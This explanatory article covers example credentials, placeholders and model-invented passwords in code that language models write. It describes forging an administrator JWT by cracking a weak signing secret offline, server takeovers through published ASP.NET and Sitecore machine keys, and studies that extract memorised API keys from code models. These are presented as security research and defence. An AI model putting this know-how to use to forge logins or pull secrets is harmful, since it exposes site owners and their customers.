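# Example credentials and placeholder values in code written by language models

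## Kinds of placeholder and example value, and what each does when the program runs

Programs that deal with other systems need credentials, such as a key to a payment account, a password for a database, or a secret for recognising logged-in users. A language model asked to write such a program usually has none of these, because they belong to whoever will run it. It writes a stand-in value instead, meaning anything written where the deployer's own key, password or address belongs. This may be the words YOUR_API_KEY, a sample key copied from a manual, a stock password such as supersecretkey, or a string of random-looking characters. Some stand-in values stop a feature from working until a person replaces them, while others work and leave the finished program open to anyone who can guess them.

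Suppose somebody asks a model for a small online shop with card payments, product photos in Amazon's cloud storage, customer logins and a database. The reply might include these lines:

```
# .env
PAYMENT_API_KEY=YOUR_API_KEY
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY
JWT_SECRET=supersecretkey
DB_PASSWORD=kT9vQ2mZx7LpR4wN

# seed.py, which runs once when the shop first starts
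create_user(email="admin@example.com", password="password", role="admin")
```

The shop is an illustration, but its parts are common. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), from the security company Invicti, reports on whole web applications that several models generated from prompts. The files contained both supersecretkey and the login admin@example.com with the password "password".

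### What the values are for

A password shows a system that the person typing it is allowed in, and an API key does the same for a program. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The payment company Stripe uses the key to authenticate each request and determine which resources the sender can reach, according to its *API keys*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) splits its access key into an ID and a secret, and a request needs both. The pair in the shop's file comes from AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*, which also tells customers to keep access keys out of their application files.

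JWT_SECRET is a signing secret, and it needs more explanation because nobody ever types it. When a customer logs in, the server gives the browser a token, a short text that states who the customer is and what role the customer has. The browser sends the token back with every later request. Many servers use a standard format for this, the JSON Web Token or JWT. Since the customer holds the token and could edit it, the server attaches a signature. With the common method HS256 the signature is

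s = HMAC-SHA256(k, m)

where m is the text of the token, k is the signing secret, and HMAC-SHA256 is a function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without k. When the token comes back, the server computes s again from the m it received and its own copy of k. If the two signatures match, it accepts the token. A customer who changes m without knowing k cannot supply the matching s.

The names to the left of the equals signs are environment variables, settings that a program receives from outside its code when it starts. A .env file lists them in plain text, and a small library loads the file at start-up. Hackers and Slackers' *Configure Flask Applications* shows how to do this in Python. This lets people share the code while the values stay on the server. Stripe prefers a secrets vault, a service that stores credentials and supplies them to programs, but accepts environment variables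 where no vault is available. Neither method protects the values in a .env file that ends up in the shared repository. A repository stores a project as a series of saved changes, called commits, and keeps the old ones, so a deleted key is still readable in earlier versions. An AI-assisted commit is one whose metadata names an AI tool as author or co-author.

A hardcoded credential is any credential written into source or configuration files, whether or not it gives access to anything. Security reports often cite the practice as number 798 in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit. *CWE-798* defines the weakness as a product containing "hard-coded credentials, such as a password or cryptographic key". That definition covers both a company's real database password and the string `supersecretkey`, so readers can't tell from the number alone what will happen when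 the program runs.

### The kinds

YOUR_API_KEY is a labelled placeholder, a value whose wording shows that somebody must replace it. The AWS pair is a documentation example, a sample published in a manual or tutorial. AWS prints the same pair in a sample credentials file and tells readers to replace it with real values.

The signing secret `supersecretkey` and the administrator's login are working defaults, which are common values that the program runs with. The database password is a model-invented secret, meaning that the model wrote out the characters itself instead of calling a random generator. Such strings can be easier to guess than they look.

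A live secret is a credential that currently grants access to a real system. The shop contains no live secrets from outside, but it would as soon as the owner replaced YOUR_API_KEY with a real payment key.

Other classifications go by the form of the string. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) sorts hardcoded credentials into eight categories, including passwords, private keys, generic tokens and "predefined patterns" such as AWS key IDs. These categories suit the paper's purpose, which is to train a secret scanner, a tool that searches code for strings that look like credentials. They are less useful for deciding whether to deploy the shop, because a sample AWS ID has the same form as one that gives access to an account.

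### Who checks the value

What a stand-in does at run time depends mostly on who holds the value it has to match.

Some credentials are externally checked, meaning that the service that issued them compares them with its own records. Stripe checks the payment key this way. YOUR_API_KEY matches nothing in Stripe's records, so the first payment request fails. Stripe lists this error as status 401, "No valid API key provided". AWS's *Common Error Types* gives status 403 for an access key ID that "doesn't exist in our records", and AWS documents nearly the same message for its file storage, where the shop would keep its photos.

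The failure comes at the first call, which may be well after the program starts. The shop shows its pages and lets customers fill their baskets, and nobody notices the missing key until a customer tries to pay. Automated tests can also miss the problem if they replace the payment service with a mock, a fake component that returns a prepared answer whatever key it receives.

One exception is the sample test key in Stripe's *Authentication*, which Stripe's servers accept so that readers can try the examples immediately. Stripe asks readers not to send personal data with it. Test keys work only in a sandbox, where API calls return simulated objects and no card network processes a payment. A shop that went online with such a key could appear to take orders but collect no money.

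By contrast, no outside party issued the signing secret or has a record of it. The server signs with k and later checks with the same k, so the check works whatever string k is. With supersecretkey in place, customers can log in and stay logged in, and ordinary customers still can't open the administrator's pages. In normal use, the shop behaves just like one with a good secret. The shop also checks the administrator's login itself, by comparing what a visitor types with the account that seed.py wrote into its user table.

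Invicti demonstrated the consequence on a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5. The file that configures and starts the application's components set the signing secret to supersecretjwt. A researcher logged in as a customer, decoded the token, changed the role from "customer" to "admin", signed the altered token with supersecretjwt and replaced the original in the browser's storage. This opened the administrator's dashboard, which gave the researcher control over orders and menu items.

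An attacker can do this without seeing the configuration file. Every customer holds their own valid token and can try candidate secrets on a private machine until one reproduces the token's signature. These attempts cause no failed logins on the server. For this reason, Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2020), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, forbid using memorable passwords directly as HS256 keys. The draft of a successor, IETF's *JWT BCP* (2026), keeps the warning about weak keys.

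The same thing happens when a documentation example lands in a self-checked place. The tutorial for Flask, a Python web framework, gives its application the secret key 'dev'. Flask's *Application Setup* describes this value as a convenience for development that should be overridden with a random one. The application reads the override from a separate configuration file, and if nobody creates that file, the application runs with 'dev'. Flask's *Deploy to Production* warns that attackers could then use the public key to modify the session cookie, Flask's equivalent of the login token. The tutorial gives a command for generating a random key and shows a sample of its output, 64 characters beginning 192b9bdd. The same string appears in the manual's configuration chapter, in the copy that Debian distributes. A developer or a model that copies the sample instead of running the command gets a key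 that looks strong but is as public as 'dev'.

Attackers have used published keys of this sort to run their own code on real servers, which is more serious than forging a login. ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, can store a page's state in a hidden field that the browser sends back, and it protects the field with "machine keys". Anyone who has the keys can craft a field that passes the check and contains code, which the server then runs. Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) describes such an attack from December 2024 and reports more than 3,000 publicly available machine keys in places such as documentation and code repositories. Microsoft also removed key samples from some of its own documentation.

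A second case followed within the year. Joven, Fleischer and colleagues (2025), in *ViewState Deserialization Zero-Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products (CVE-2025-53690)*, traced an intrusion to a sample machine key in deployment guides from 2017 and earlier for Sitecore, a system for managing websites. Customers had deployed Sitecore with the sample key. The attacker then created administrator accounts and reached other machines on the network. In both cases, people deployed a published key, but the server's check gives the same result no matter who copied it.

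MITRE draws a similar line within CWE-798. In the "inbound" variant, the product checks what a visitor submits against a credential of its own, and in the "outbound" variant, it presents a credential to another component. Inbound credentials are usually self-checked and outbound ones externally checked, but the deciding fact is who set the value at the other end, as databases show. The shop presents DB_PASSWORD to a database, which is outbound, yet generated projects often start their own database from the same configuration. The database and the shop then read the password from the same line, so any string works. If the owner connects the shop to an existing database instead, the string has to match a password that somebody else chose, and the first connection fails. MITRE's own outbound example logs in to a database as "scott" with the password "tiger", and MITRE notes that the code "will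 run successfully".

### Three questions to ask of any value

Does it open a real system now? Will the program run with it? Could a stranger know or guess it? For the shop, with a real payment key added for comparison, the answers are these:

| Value | Opens a real system now? | Will the program run with it? | Could a stranger know or guess it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled placeholder: YOUR_API_KEY as payment key | No | It starts, then fails at the first payment | Yes, to no effect |
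| Documentation example: the AWS sample pair | No | It starts, then fails at the first photo upload | Yes, to no effect |
| Working default: supersecretkey as signing secret | The shop itself, once it is online | Yes | Yes |
| Working default: admin@example.com / password | The shop itself, once it is online | Yes | Yes |
| Model-invented secret: the database password | The shop's database, once it exists | Yes, if the same files set up the database | Anyone who reads the code can; others may be able to guess it |
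| Live secret: a real payment key in the file | Yes | Yes | Anyone who reads the code can |

The effect of a placeholder value depends on where and when it is used. `YOUR_API_KEY` is harmless as a payment key, but if it were used as `JWT_SECRET`, the program would run with a secret about as easy to guess as `supersecretkey`. When the model writes `supersecretkey`, the string gives access to nothing because the shop isn't online yet. Once it is, the same string gives access to a real system, and strangers already have it on their lists of secrets to try.

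### Names and addresses reserved for examples

Besides example credentials, generated code contains sample email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. These are part of documentation residue, which is anything carried over from a manual or tutorial that does not belong in the finished program, including debug settings. Internet standards reserve some domain names and IP addresses for examples, so that one left in the code does not reach anyone. There are no equivalent reserved values for keys.

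In *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, Eastlake and Panitz (1999) list as reserved the domains example.com, example.net and example.org, along with every name that ends in .test, .example, .invalid or .localhost. They warn that examples meant only for documentation "can end up being coded and released". The shop's admin@example.com is safe as an address because no stranger can register the domain and collect the administrator's mail. The reservation also protects third parties from the shop, but it doesn't secure the shop's administrator account, where the address is still half of a working login.

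*IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists three blocks of 256 addresses each for use in examples: 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24. These addresses will never be assigned to anyone, and network operators should filter them out, so a program that uses 192.0.2.10 as its mail server's address should get no answer. Stripe uses the first block as an example in its instructions for restricting a key to known servers. A shop owner who copied it unchanged would have a key that none of the shop's servers could use.

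A name that only sounds like an example has no such protection. If the model had written admin@myshop.com, the domain might already belong to a real business, or somebody might register it next year, and order notices or password-reset links would go to that owner. Numeric addresses carry the same risk. Arkko and colleagues note that writers of documentation had used 128.66.0.0/16 in examples although nobody had reserved it, and that the block remains available for ordinary assignment. Code that still contains one of those addresses may one day connect to a stranger's machine and send it the data meant for the program's own server, including passwords.

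## Where the values come from: documentation, repeated examples and memorised secrets

A language model fills the slot after `SECRET_KEY=` in the same way as it writes the rest of a program, by predicting one small piece of text after another. The pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 49,152 entries in the open code model that *StarCoder* (2023) describes. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete value is the product of these steps:

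P(s | c) = p(s₁ | c) × p(s₂ | c, s₁) × … × p(sₘ | c, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Here c is the text before the slot, and s₁ to sₘ are the tokens of the value.

Training sets the model's probabilities by adjusting it, at each position in a very large collection of text, so that the token that came next becomes a little more probable. This works the same way whether the token belongs to a company's live key, a sample key in a manual or somebody's joke password.

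A made-up example shows why a model favours repeated values. Suppose the training files contain 1,000 lines that begin with `SECRET_KEY=`. Fifty continue with `supersecretkey`, and the other 950 each continue with a different random string of letters and digits. For simplicity, suppose also that each character is one token and that the model has learned the frequencies exactly. There are 62 letters and digits, so about 15 of the random strings start with each. That gives "s" a probability of about 6.5% and every other character about 1.5%. After "s", the probability of "u" is 77%, and after "su" the rest of `supersecretkey` is nearly certain. Software that always picks the most likely token will therefore write `supersecretkey` every time, even though 95% of the lines contain something else.

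The software often draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and in that case the value usually starts with some other character. If the model has memorised one of the 950 strings, it may then reproduce that string. Otherwise the following characters remain uncertain, and the result is a model-invented secret, a string that no file contained.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied how often a string must occur in training data before a model can recite it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they examined web addresses that occurred different numbers of times in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The largest version had fully memorised an address after 33 occurrences, which could all be in a single document. The small version reproduced only one address, which had occurred 359 times.

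Later experiments deliberately planted the strings in training data. *PrivCode* (2025) reports on code models whose training samples contained invented personal details, such as passwords and IP addresses. The average number of leaked IP addresses was 0 when the samples appeared five times, 26.25 at ten times and 32.5 at a hundred. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, models memorised a password that appeared once better when the training collection was smaller. Models could also forget sensitive text that did not reappear later in training. A model is therefore much more likely to recall a sample that thousands of projects share than a key that one developer published once.

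### People copied sample keys first

Sample values become common because people paste them into their own projects. The ASP.NET machine keys described earlier, which protect the hidden field in a web page, are an example. ASP.NET can generate these keys itself, but a website that runs on several servers needs the same keys on all of them, since a visitor's next request may reach a different server. Somebody then has to write the keys into a configuration file, and they can paste a sample line from a guide.

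Many earlier attacks on the hidden field used stolen keys, often sold on dark-web forums. Microsoft considers the published keys potentially more dangerous because they are in several repositories and developers may have copied them into their own code unchanged. The figure of more than 3,000 is a count of keys, not of websites open to attack. Microsoft published hashes of the keys, which identify each key without revealing it, and a script that site owners can use to check their own keys against them. It also warns that changing the key will not remove an intruder who has already used it.

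The Sitecore case is even plainer, because the victims had followed the manual. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53690* (2025), the entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, covers customers who used the deployment instructions for version 9.0 or earlier, and rates the severity at 9.0 out of 10. It classifies the problem as CWE-502, the category for programs that unpack data from untrusted senders, so a search for hardcoded credentials under CWE-798 would miss it.

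The flaw's record appeared on 3 September 2025, and the next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Federal civilian agencies had until 25 September to fix it, according to The Record's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Sitecore zero-day following hacking reports*. Sitecore no longer leaves the choice of key to the customer. Updated deployments generate a unique key automatically, as Joven and colleagues report.

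These guides date from 2017 and earlier, years before GitHub released its code assistant Copilot in 2021, so this copying began without help from language models. When a project containing a pasted sample ends up in a public repository, it adds another copy of the sample to the text that the next model learns from.

### How much official documentation explains

If models mainly followed official documentation, they would write good code for services whose documentation gives good advice. *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys* (Leon, 2024) describes a small test from December 2024 that roughly checks this idea. Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, asked popular language models in separate requests to send a message to a Slack channel using Slack's Python library and to make a $1 charge using Stripe's. Slack's documentation recommended environment variables.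 Stripe's, by Leon's account, recommended putting the key in the code, though Stripe no longer advises this.

Leon counts ten models in the summary but nine in the description of the method. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models ran in their makers' chat programs and the open models on the hosting service Hugging Face, all with default settings. Most models wrote the credential into the code, even for Slack, though the newest and most advanced did best. None of the models had the user's Slack token or Stripe key, so any credential they wrote was a placeholder or someone else's.

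The Slack result counts against official documentation as the main cause, because most models produced the unsafe version even though the manual showed the safe one. Leon suspects that the cause is the millions of open-source repositories that contain hardcoded keys, and Invicti explains its own findings the same way. The Stripe result doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the manual and common practice both encouraged hardcoding. Settling the question would take an experiment, such as training two models on the same code with different manuals. Two prompts are also weak evidence of how often models hardcode keys in general, and the models tested are now two years old.

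Leon also put the same two requests to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two places within the code editor VS Code. The model hardcoded the credentials in the chat window but used environment variables in the view for editing a Python file. Leon intercepted the traffic and found that the background instructions didn't mention security in either case. So the surrounding text, the c in the formula above, can apparently change the answer even when it doesn't mention security. One possible reason is that a source file open in the editor resembles finished projects, while a chat question resembles a tutorial, but the test doesn't establish that, and chance could account for some of the difference. A filter in the editor labelled the chat answer "Hardcoded Credentials", but the only sign of this on the screen was a small line reading "1 vulnerability", which Leon overlooked the first ten times.

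### Secrets recited from training data

Public repositories contain leaked live keys as well as samples, and a model can memorise both. The best-known measurement is in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), in which Huang, Li and colleagues tested Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in the summer of 2023 and four other models early in 2024. They collected 900 files from GitHub, 50 for each of 18 kinds of credential, then deleted the credential from every file and had the tool fill the gap.

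Copilot could offer up to ten suggestions per file and returned 8,127 in total. Of these, 2,702 passed filters that checked whether a string had the right format for the service, looked random enough, and contained no obvious pattern or English word. Passing the filters only means that a string looks like a key, so Huang and colleagues searched GitHub for the strings to find out which ones the tools had memorised. They reasoned that a tool would almost never produce by chance a long random string that already existed there.

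| Tool | Strings that passed the filters | Found on GitHub | Same key as in the original file | Key from somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 103 | 97 |
| CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini | 444 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 94 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

About 7% of Copilot's convincing strings were copies of something on GitHub. The true share may be higher, since the search covers only the current main version of each repository and misses keys that their owners have deleted. Copilot appears to have invented most of the rest.

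For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues did not test whether most of the 200 keys still worked. They sent requests only for three kinds of payment test key, and found two valid keys. Both were samples from Stripe's own documentation, and several of the six tools had produced them. The experiment therefore found no working key that belonged to a private owner, though some of the untested keys may have worked.

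Secondary accounts are unclear about whether the credentials still worked. The security company GitGuardian correctly notes that the researchers did not confirm whether the 200 credentials were still active, but later in the same article it says that the models can suggest "valid and operational secrets found in their training data". Part of the confusion comes from the word "valid", which GitGuardian uses for strings that passed the filters and the paper uses only for keys that a service accepted.

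The set-up was also close to a worst case. Each prompt was a real file that had contained a real key, so it reproduced the context in which that key might have appeared in the training data. When the researchers wrote their own short prompts, five for each kind of credential, only 8 of Copilot's strings turned up on GitHub, and four of the six tools gave none. A request for a new online shop is more like these short prompts.

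Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. With the filter on, the number of convincing strings fell by about half, but some of the remaining ones were still copies. The filter compares a suggestion together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, so it can miss a memorised key when the surrounding code is new.

### What separates a recited key from an invented one

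A recited key and an invented key can look the same, but the model assigns different probabilities to their tokens. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) recorded these probabilities for the open model StarCoder2-15B. They gave it 2,400 code fragments that each ended just after the fixed opening characters of a key, and from the results they assembled 311 real keys and 311 fake ones. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared on GitHub and was not merely a usage example.

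For real keys, the first few tokens usually had low probabilities. The probabilities then climbed quickly and stayed high, exceeding 0.9 by the tenth token in all 100 of the real Google keys. The made-up example above shows the same pattern, where "s" is a weak guess and everything after "su" is nearly certain. The opening characters identify one stored string, which determines the remaining characters. For fake keys, the probabilities remained scattered, and many were anywhere between 0 and 0.9 at the tenth token.

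Real keys also had higher probabilities overall, and the chosen token had a larger lead over the runner-up. Some fake keys could be recognised by a repeating loop such as "2-2-2-2", which makes the characters less varied as the string goes on. A smaller difference was that real keys tended to consist of tokens with several characters each, while fake ones often grew by one character at a time.

These traits distinguish memorised strings from invented ones, but a memorised string can be a harmless sample rather than a live secret. Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these traits and tested it on five models. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 96%, and was lowest for DeepSeek-Coder. That model had memorised a sample key ending in the word EXAMPLE and gave its tokens probabilities as high as those of a real secret, so the classifier labelled them as real. The study's count of real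 keys may also include samples, because it counted any accepted key as real and Stripe's sample test key works. People reading the finished code also can't see the token probabilities.

The results for Amazon's cloud service show the effect of repetition most directly. Nie and colleagues extended their test to eight more kinds of credential. The AWS key ID was the most common of these on GitHub, yet each model produced only between zero and four real ones. They attribute this to the models having mostly memorised widely shared examples such as AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, the sample in the shop's file. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar in Copilot. Almost none of its AWS key IDs passed the filters, and "EXAMPLE" was the word the filters caught most often across all kinds of key. For this service, at least, the models seem to have learned to produce the manual's sample instead of leaked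 keys.

Newer models still output memorised keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained two DeepSeek keys and a Google key from Qwen3-27B, one DeepSeek key from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six appeared on GitHub. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models output such keys, and the researchers did not test whether any key worked. A key that appears on GitHub could also be a shared sample rather than a real secret.

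A controlled experiment in the same paper found that models often fail to reproduce a key even when they have recently trained on it. Zhao and colleagues gave three open models extra training on code with known keys, 100 from each of five services. They then prompted the models with slightly altered versions of that code and took the most likely answer. On average, the models reproduced between 28 and 44 keys out of 100, depending on the model. Every model reproduced more than half of the Google keys, but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys.

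### How cleaning the data can teach placeholders

Model developers try to keep real secrets out of training data, and one common method is to replace them with placeholders. For *StarCoder*, 1,399 paid workers marked names, email addresses, passwords, keys and other personal details in 12,000 code files. The developers trained a detector on these files and ran it over the whole collection. They replaced each key it found with `<KEY>`, used placeholders of the same form for passwords, names and email addresses, and replaced IP addresses with one of five artificial private addresses.

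The detector found about 81% of the keys in a test set. At that rate, it would replace some 770 of the 950 random strings in the made-up example with the same label. The label would then follow `SECRET_KEY=` in 77% of the lines, compared with 5% for `supersecretkey`. Given how training works, a model would easily memorise this label, although each of the strings it replaced was too rare to memorise. Only a count of such models' output could show how often they actually write the label.

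To reduce false alarms during cleaning, *StarCoder* also left a detected key alone if it was shorter than nine characters or if a gibberish detector did not classify it as gibberish. Random-looking keys therefore disappeared, while stand-ins made of readable words, such as `YOUR_API_KEY` and `supersecretkey`, had a good chance of staying. As a result, readable stand-ins make up a larger share of the values that remain.

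Example email addresses had less protection from masking. The workers had marked 1,407 addresses as examples, and the developers saw no need to hide placeholders. But they dropped the distinction because the detector was so poor at telling examples from real data. As a result, a label could replace an address such as admin@example.com, just as it would a real one. The detector also missed about a fifth of the keys, which leaves some real ones for a model to memorise.

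Other developers adopted the method. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of code models from IBM, describes the same detector and labels. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) applies the detector to source code, GitHub discussions and the question-and-answer site StackOverflow. In documentation, however, the developers removed names, keys and email addresses but left passwords in place. An instruction in a manual to create an administrator with the password "password" would have remained intact.

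Developers can also leave secrets in the data if they limit how much the model learns from any single example. *PrivCode* tested differential privacy, which does this by adding noise during training. With a fairly strict setting, none of the planted details leaked, even those that occurred a hundred times. Developers still train models on code in which labels have replaced keys and passwords. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, lists part of the StarCoder collection, which was cleaned this way, among the training data of a new model.

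## Passwords and keys that the model makes up

When a model neither recalls a stored key nor writes a label such as `<KEY>`, it makes up a string, as it did for the shop's database password, kT9vQ2mZx7LpR4wN. How hard this password is to guess depends on which other strings the same process could have produced and how likely each was. Most people would call it strong because it has 16 characters, mixes letters with digits and contains no word, but these features are a poor guide to its actual strength.

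Suppose two people both use the PIN 7294. One rolled a ten-sided die four times, and the other always picks from the same three PINs. A thief who knows their habits faces 10,000 possibilities in the first case and three in the second. A password written by a model is more like the second person's PIN, although the set of possibilities is much larger and some are far more likely than others.

### Entropy in bits

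Entropy puts a number on this unpredictability. If a process can give n different results with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

When all n results are equally likely, this comes to log₂ n. The PIN from the die has about 13.3 bits, and a PIN from a list of three has at most 1.6. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so 20 bits correspond to about a million.

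A good password generator picks each character independently, with every allowed character equally likely. If it has 70 characters to choose from (upper- and lowercase letters, ten digits and eight symbols), each character it picks adds log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy. A 16-character password then has about 98 bits, or 2⁹⁸ possibilities, which is far too many for anyone to try.

Password-strength meters estimate a password's strength from its characters, common formats and lists of words, so they can't account for how it was generated. Several meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, estimated the strength of a password from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 100 bits, according to Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026). Another, zxcvbn, estimated that cracking it would take "centuries".

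### Fifty requests to one model

Irregular, an AI security company, then sent Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. It got only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times, three others appeared twice each, and 26 appeared once.

Even the passwords that occurred only once were similar. All 50 contained L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice. A fair generator produces a 16-character password without repeats only about 16% of the time, so 50 in a row can't be due to chance. Irregular suggests that repeated characters may make a string look less random.

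To estimate the entropy, Irregular counted how often each character occurred at each position. Of the 50 passwords, 26 began with G, nine with k, seven with g, and two each with x, T, K and j. The first character therefore has

H₁ = −(0.52 log₂ 0.52 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14 + 4 × 0.04 log₂ 0.04) ≈ 2.08 bits

compared with 6.13 for a fair generator. Adding up all the positions gave about 27 bits for the whole password, where a random one would have 98. A computer can run through the 134 million possibilities that 27 bits represent in seconds, provided that the attacker can test guesses privately and each test is quick. The shop's signing secret allows exactly that, since any customer can check guesses against their own login token.

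The figure of 27 bits is only rough. It adds up the uncertainty at each position as if each character were independent of the ones before it, but the list shows that they are closely linked. All 26 passwords that begin with G continue with `7$kL9#m`, so the seven characters after a G added no uncertainty in this sample. The sum still includes some uncertainty for each of them, which pushes the estimate up.

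The small sample lowers the entropy estimate. Characters that the model rarely writes may not appear in 50 passwords, and the estimate for any position cannot exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, even if the generator is perfectly random. The passwords also varied in length from 14 to 16 characters, so there are fewer examples for the last positions.

Applying the formula to whole passwords instead of individual characters accounts for the dependence between characters and gives 4.0 bits. But this method would give only 5.6 bits for a sample of 50 passwords that were all different, so it badly underestimates the entropy when a model can produce many rare passwords. The true entropy for this request is probably between 4 and 27 bits.

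### What the first guess is worth

Entropy is an average over all the strings a model might write, and an attacker starts with the likeliest. Min-entropy measures how good that first guess is:

H_min = −log₂ p_max

Here p_max is the probability of the most common result. If `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` has a probability of 0.36, the first guess succeeds 36% of the time, and the min-entropy is about 1.5 bits. Four guesses would have covered 24 of the 50 passwords. This attacker needs only a few guesses, so locking an account after five failed logins gives much less protection than it would against someone who needs millions.

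With 50 samples, the real probability of the most common password could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, or a min-entropy of 1 to 2 bits. Guessing gets harder after the first few attempts. Since 26 of the 50 passwords occurred only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about half of further requests would return one not yet on the list. The patterns would still narrow the search for those passwords, but how much depends on the rough figures above.

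The best first guess also depends on the request and the settings. Irregular reached Opus 4.6 through Amazon's cloud service, without the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat app. GitGuardian later collected 200 passwords from the same model. Only 35% were distinct, but they all started with a lowercase letter, so none of them was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. An attacker who doesn't know the request and the settings can't count on a 36% chance of being right on the first guess.

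### Reading the probabilities directly

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Irregular could read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many samples. OpenAI's programming interface can return the five most probable tokens at each step with their probabilities, and nearly every token in these passwords is a single character.

In the response that Irregular examined, the first password was 20 characters long. It had a 46% chance of starting with v, and the characters outside the five most likely had a combined probability of 18.7%. Treating those as one character gives about 2.19 bits of entropy for the first position. Most of the later characters had less than one bit, which makes them easier to guess than a coin toss. The fifteenth had a 99.7% chance of being a 2. The whole password had about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length.

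This method accounts for how characters depend on each other, because the model computes each probability from all the preceding text. However, it covers only one password, which happened to begin with a capital V. If it had begun with v, the later characters would have had different probabilities. Grouping the rare characters together also lowers the total slightly. The result is a good indication of how little choice there was at each step of this password, but a weaker estimate of the entropy across all the passwords GPT-5.2 might write.

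GPT-5.2's output also shows that passwords can be weak even when none repeat. GitGuardian found no duplicates from OpenAI's GPT-5 family in its samples of 200, but 52% of the passwords from GPT-5.2 contained the pair `7!`, and 6% contained the sequence `vQ7!mZ`. Passwords from the open model Llama 3.3 70B were far more regular, with 96% containing `Gx#8dL`.

In an earlier test, from 2025, a data scientist at the security company Kaspersky generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and found weak passwords with recurring patterns. Depending on the model, between 26% and 32% of the passwords lacked a digit or special character, although the models' answers listed both as requirements. An algorithm for testing password strength rated 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's as too weak, as Malay Mail (2025) reported.

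### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

The software that picks the next token has a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less common. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal.

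Irregular had generated the 50 passwords at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting chosen by the coding agent that wrote the test script. At 0, Opus 4.6 gave `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` in all ten requests. At 1.0, the highest value Anthropic allows, it gave the same string in two of ten requests, and the other eight passwords followed the familiar patterns.

Raising the temperature would not fix a password like the one from GPT-5.2 either. Suppose the fifteenth character has a 99.7% probability of being a 2, and a single alternative has the other 0.3%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers the probability of the 2 to about 95%.

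Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, raised the temperature of open models to as high as 10. They asked for random numbers, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with each digit equally likely, and compared many separate answers with the requested distribution. The answers came closer to it as the temperature rose but still failed the statistical tests. At the extreme settings, the models began to break the required answer format, so a password made that way could contain stray text.

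The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data, like the one in the previous section's made-up example, would write quite varied strings. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the open model Olmo 3 for a random digit. The version with only the initial training gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the one with further training for reasoning gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

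Strong models can describe what a random choice should look like, but they lack the random number needed to make one. Gu and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. In 1,024 separate calls, it picked one of the four servers only about once. But when the prompt supplied a random number, the larger models could convert it into a choice with the right probabilities. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction from earlier work, in which models could describe a distribution correctly but not sample from it.

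The models named in these three password studies all date from early 2026 or before. Evidence on later models comes from simpler random choices. For *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models in July questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages and with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The answers to a typical question had an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 6.6 bits for a fair draw from 100 numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

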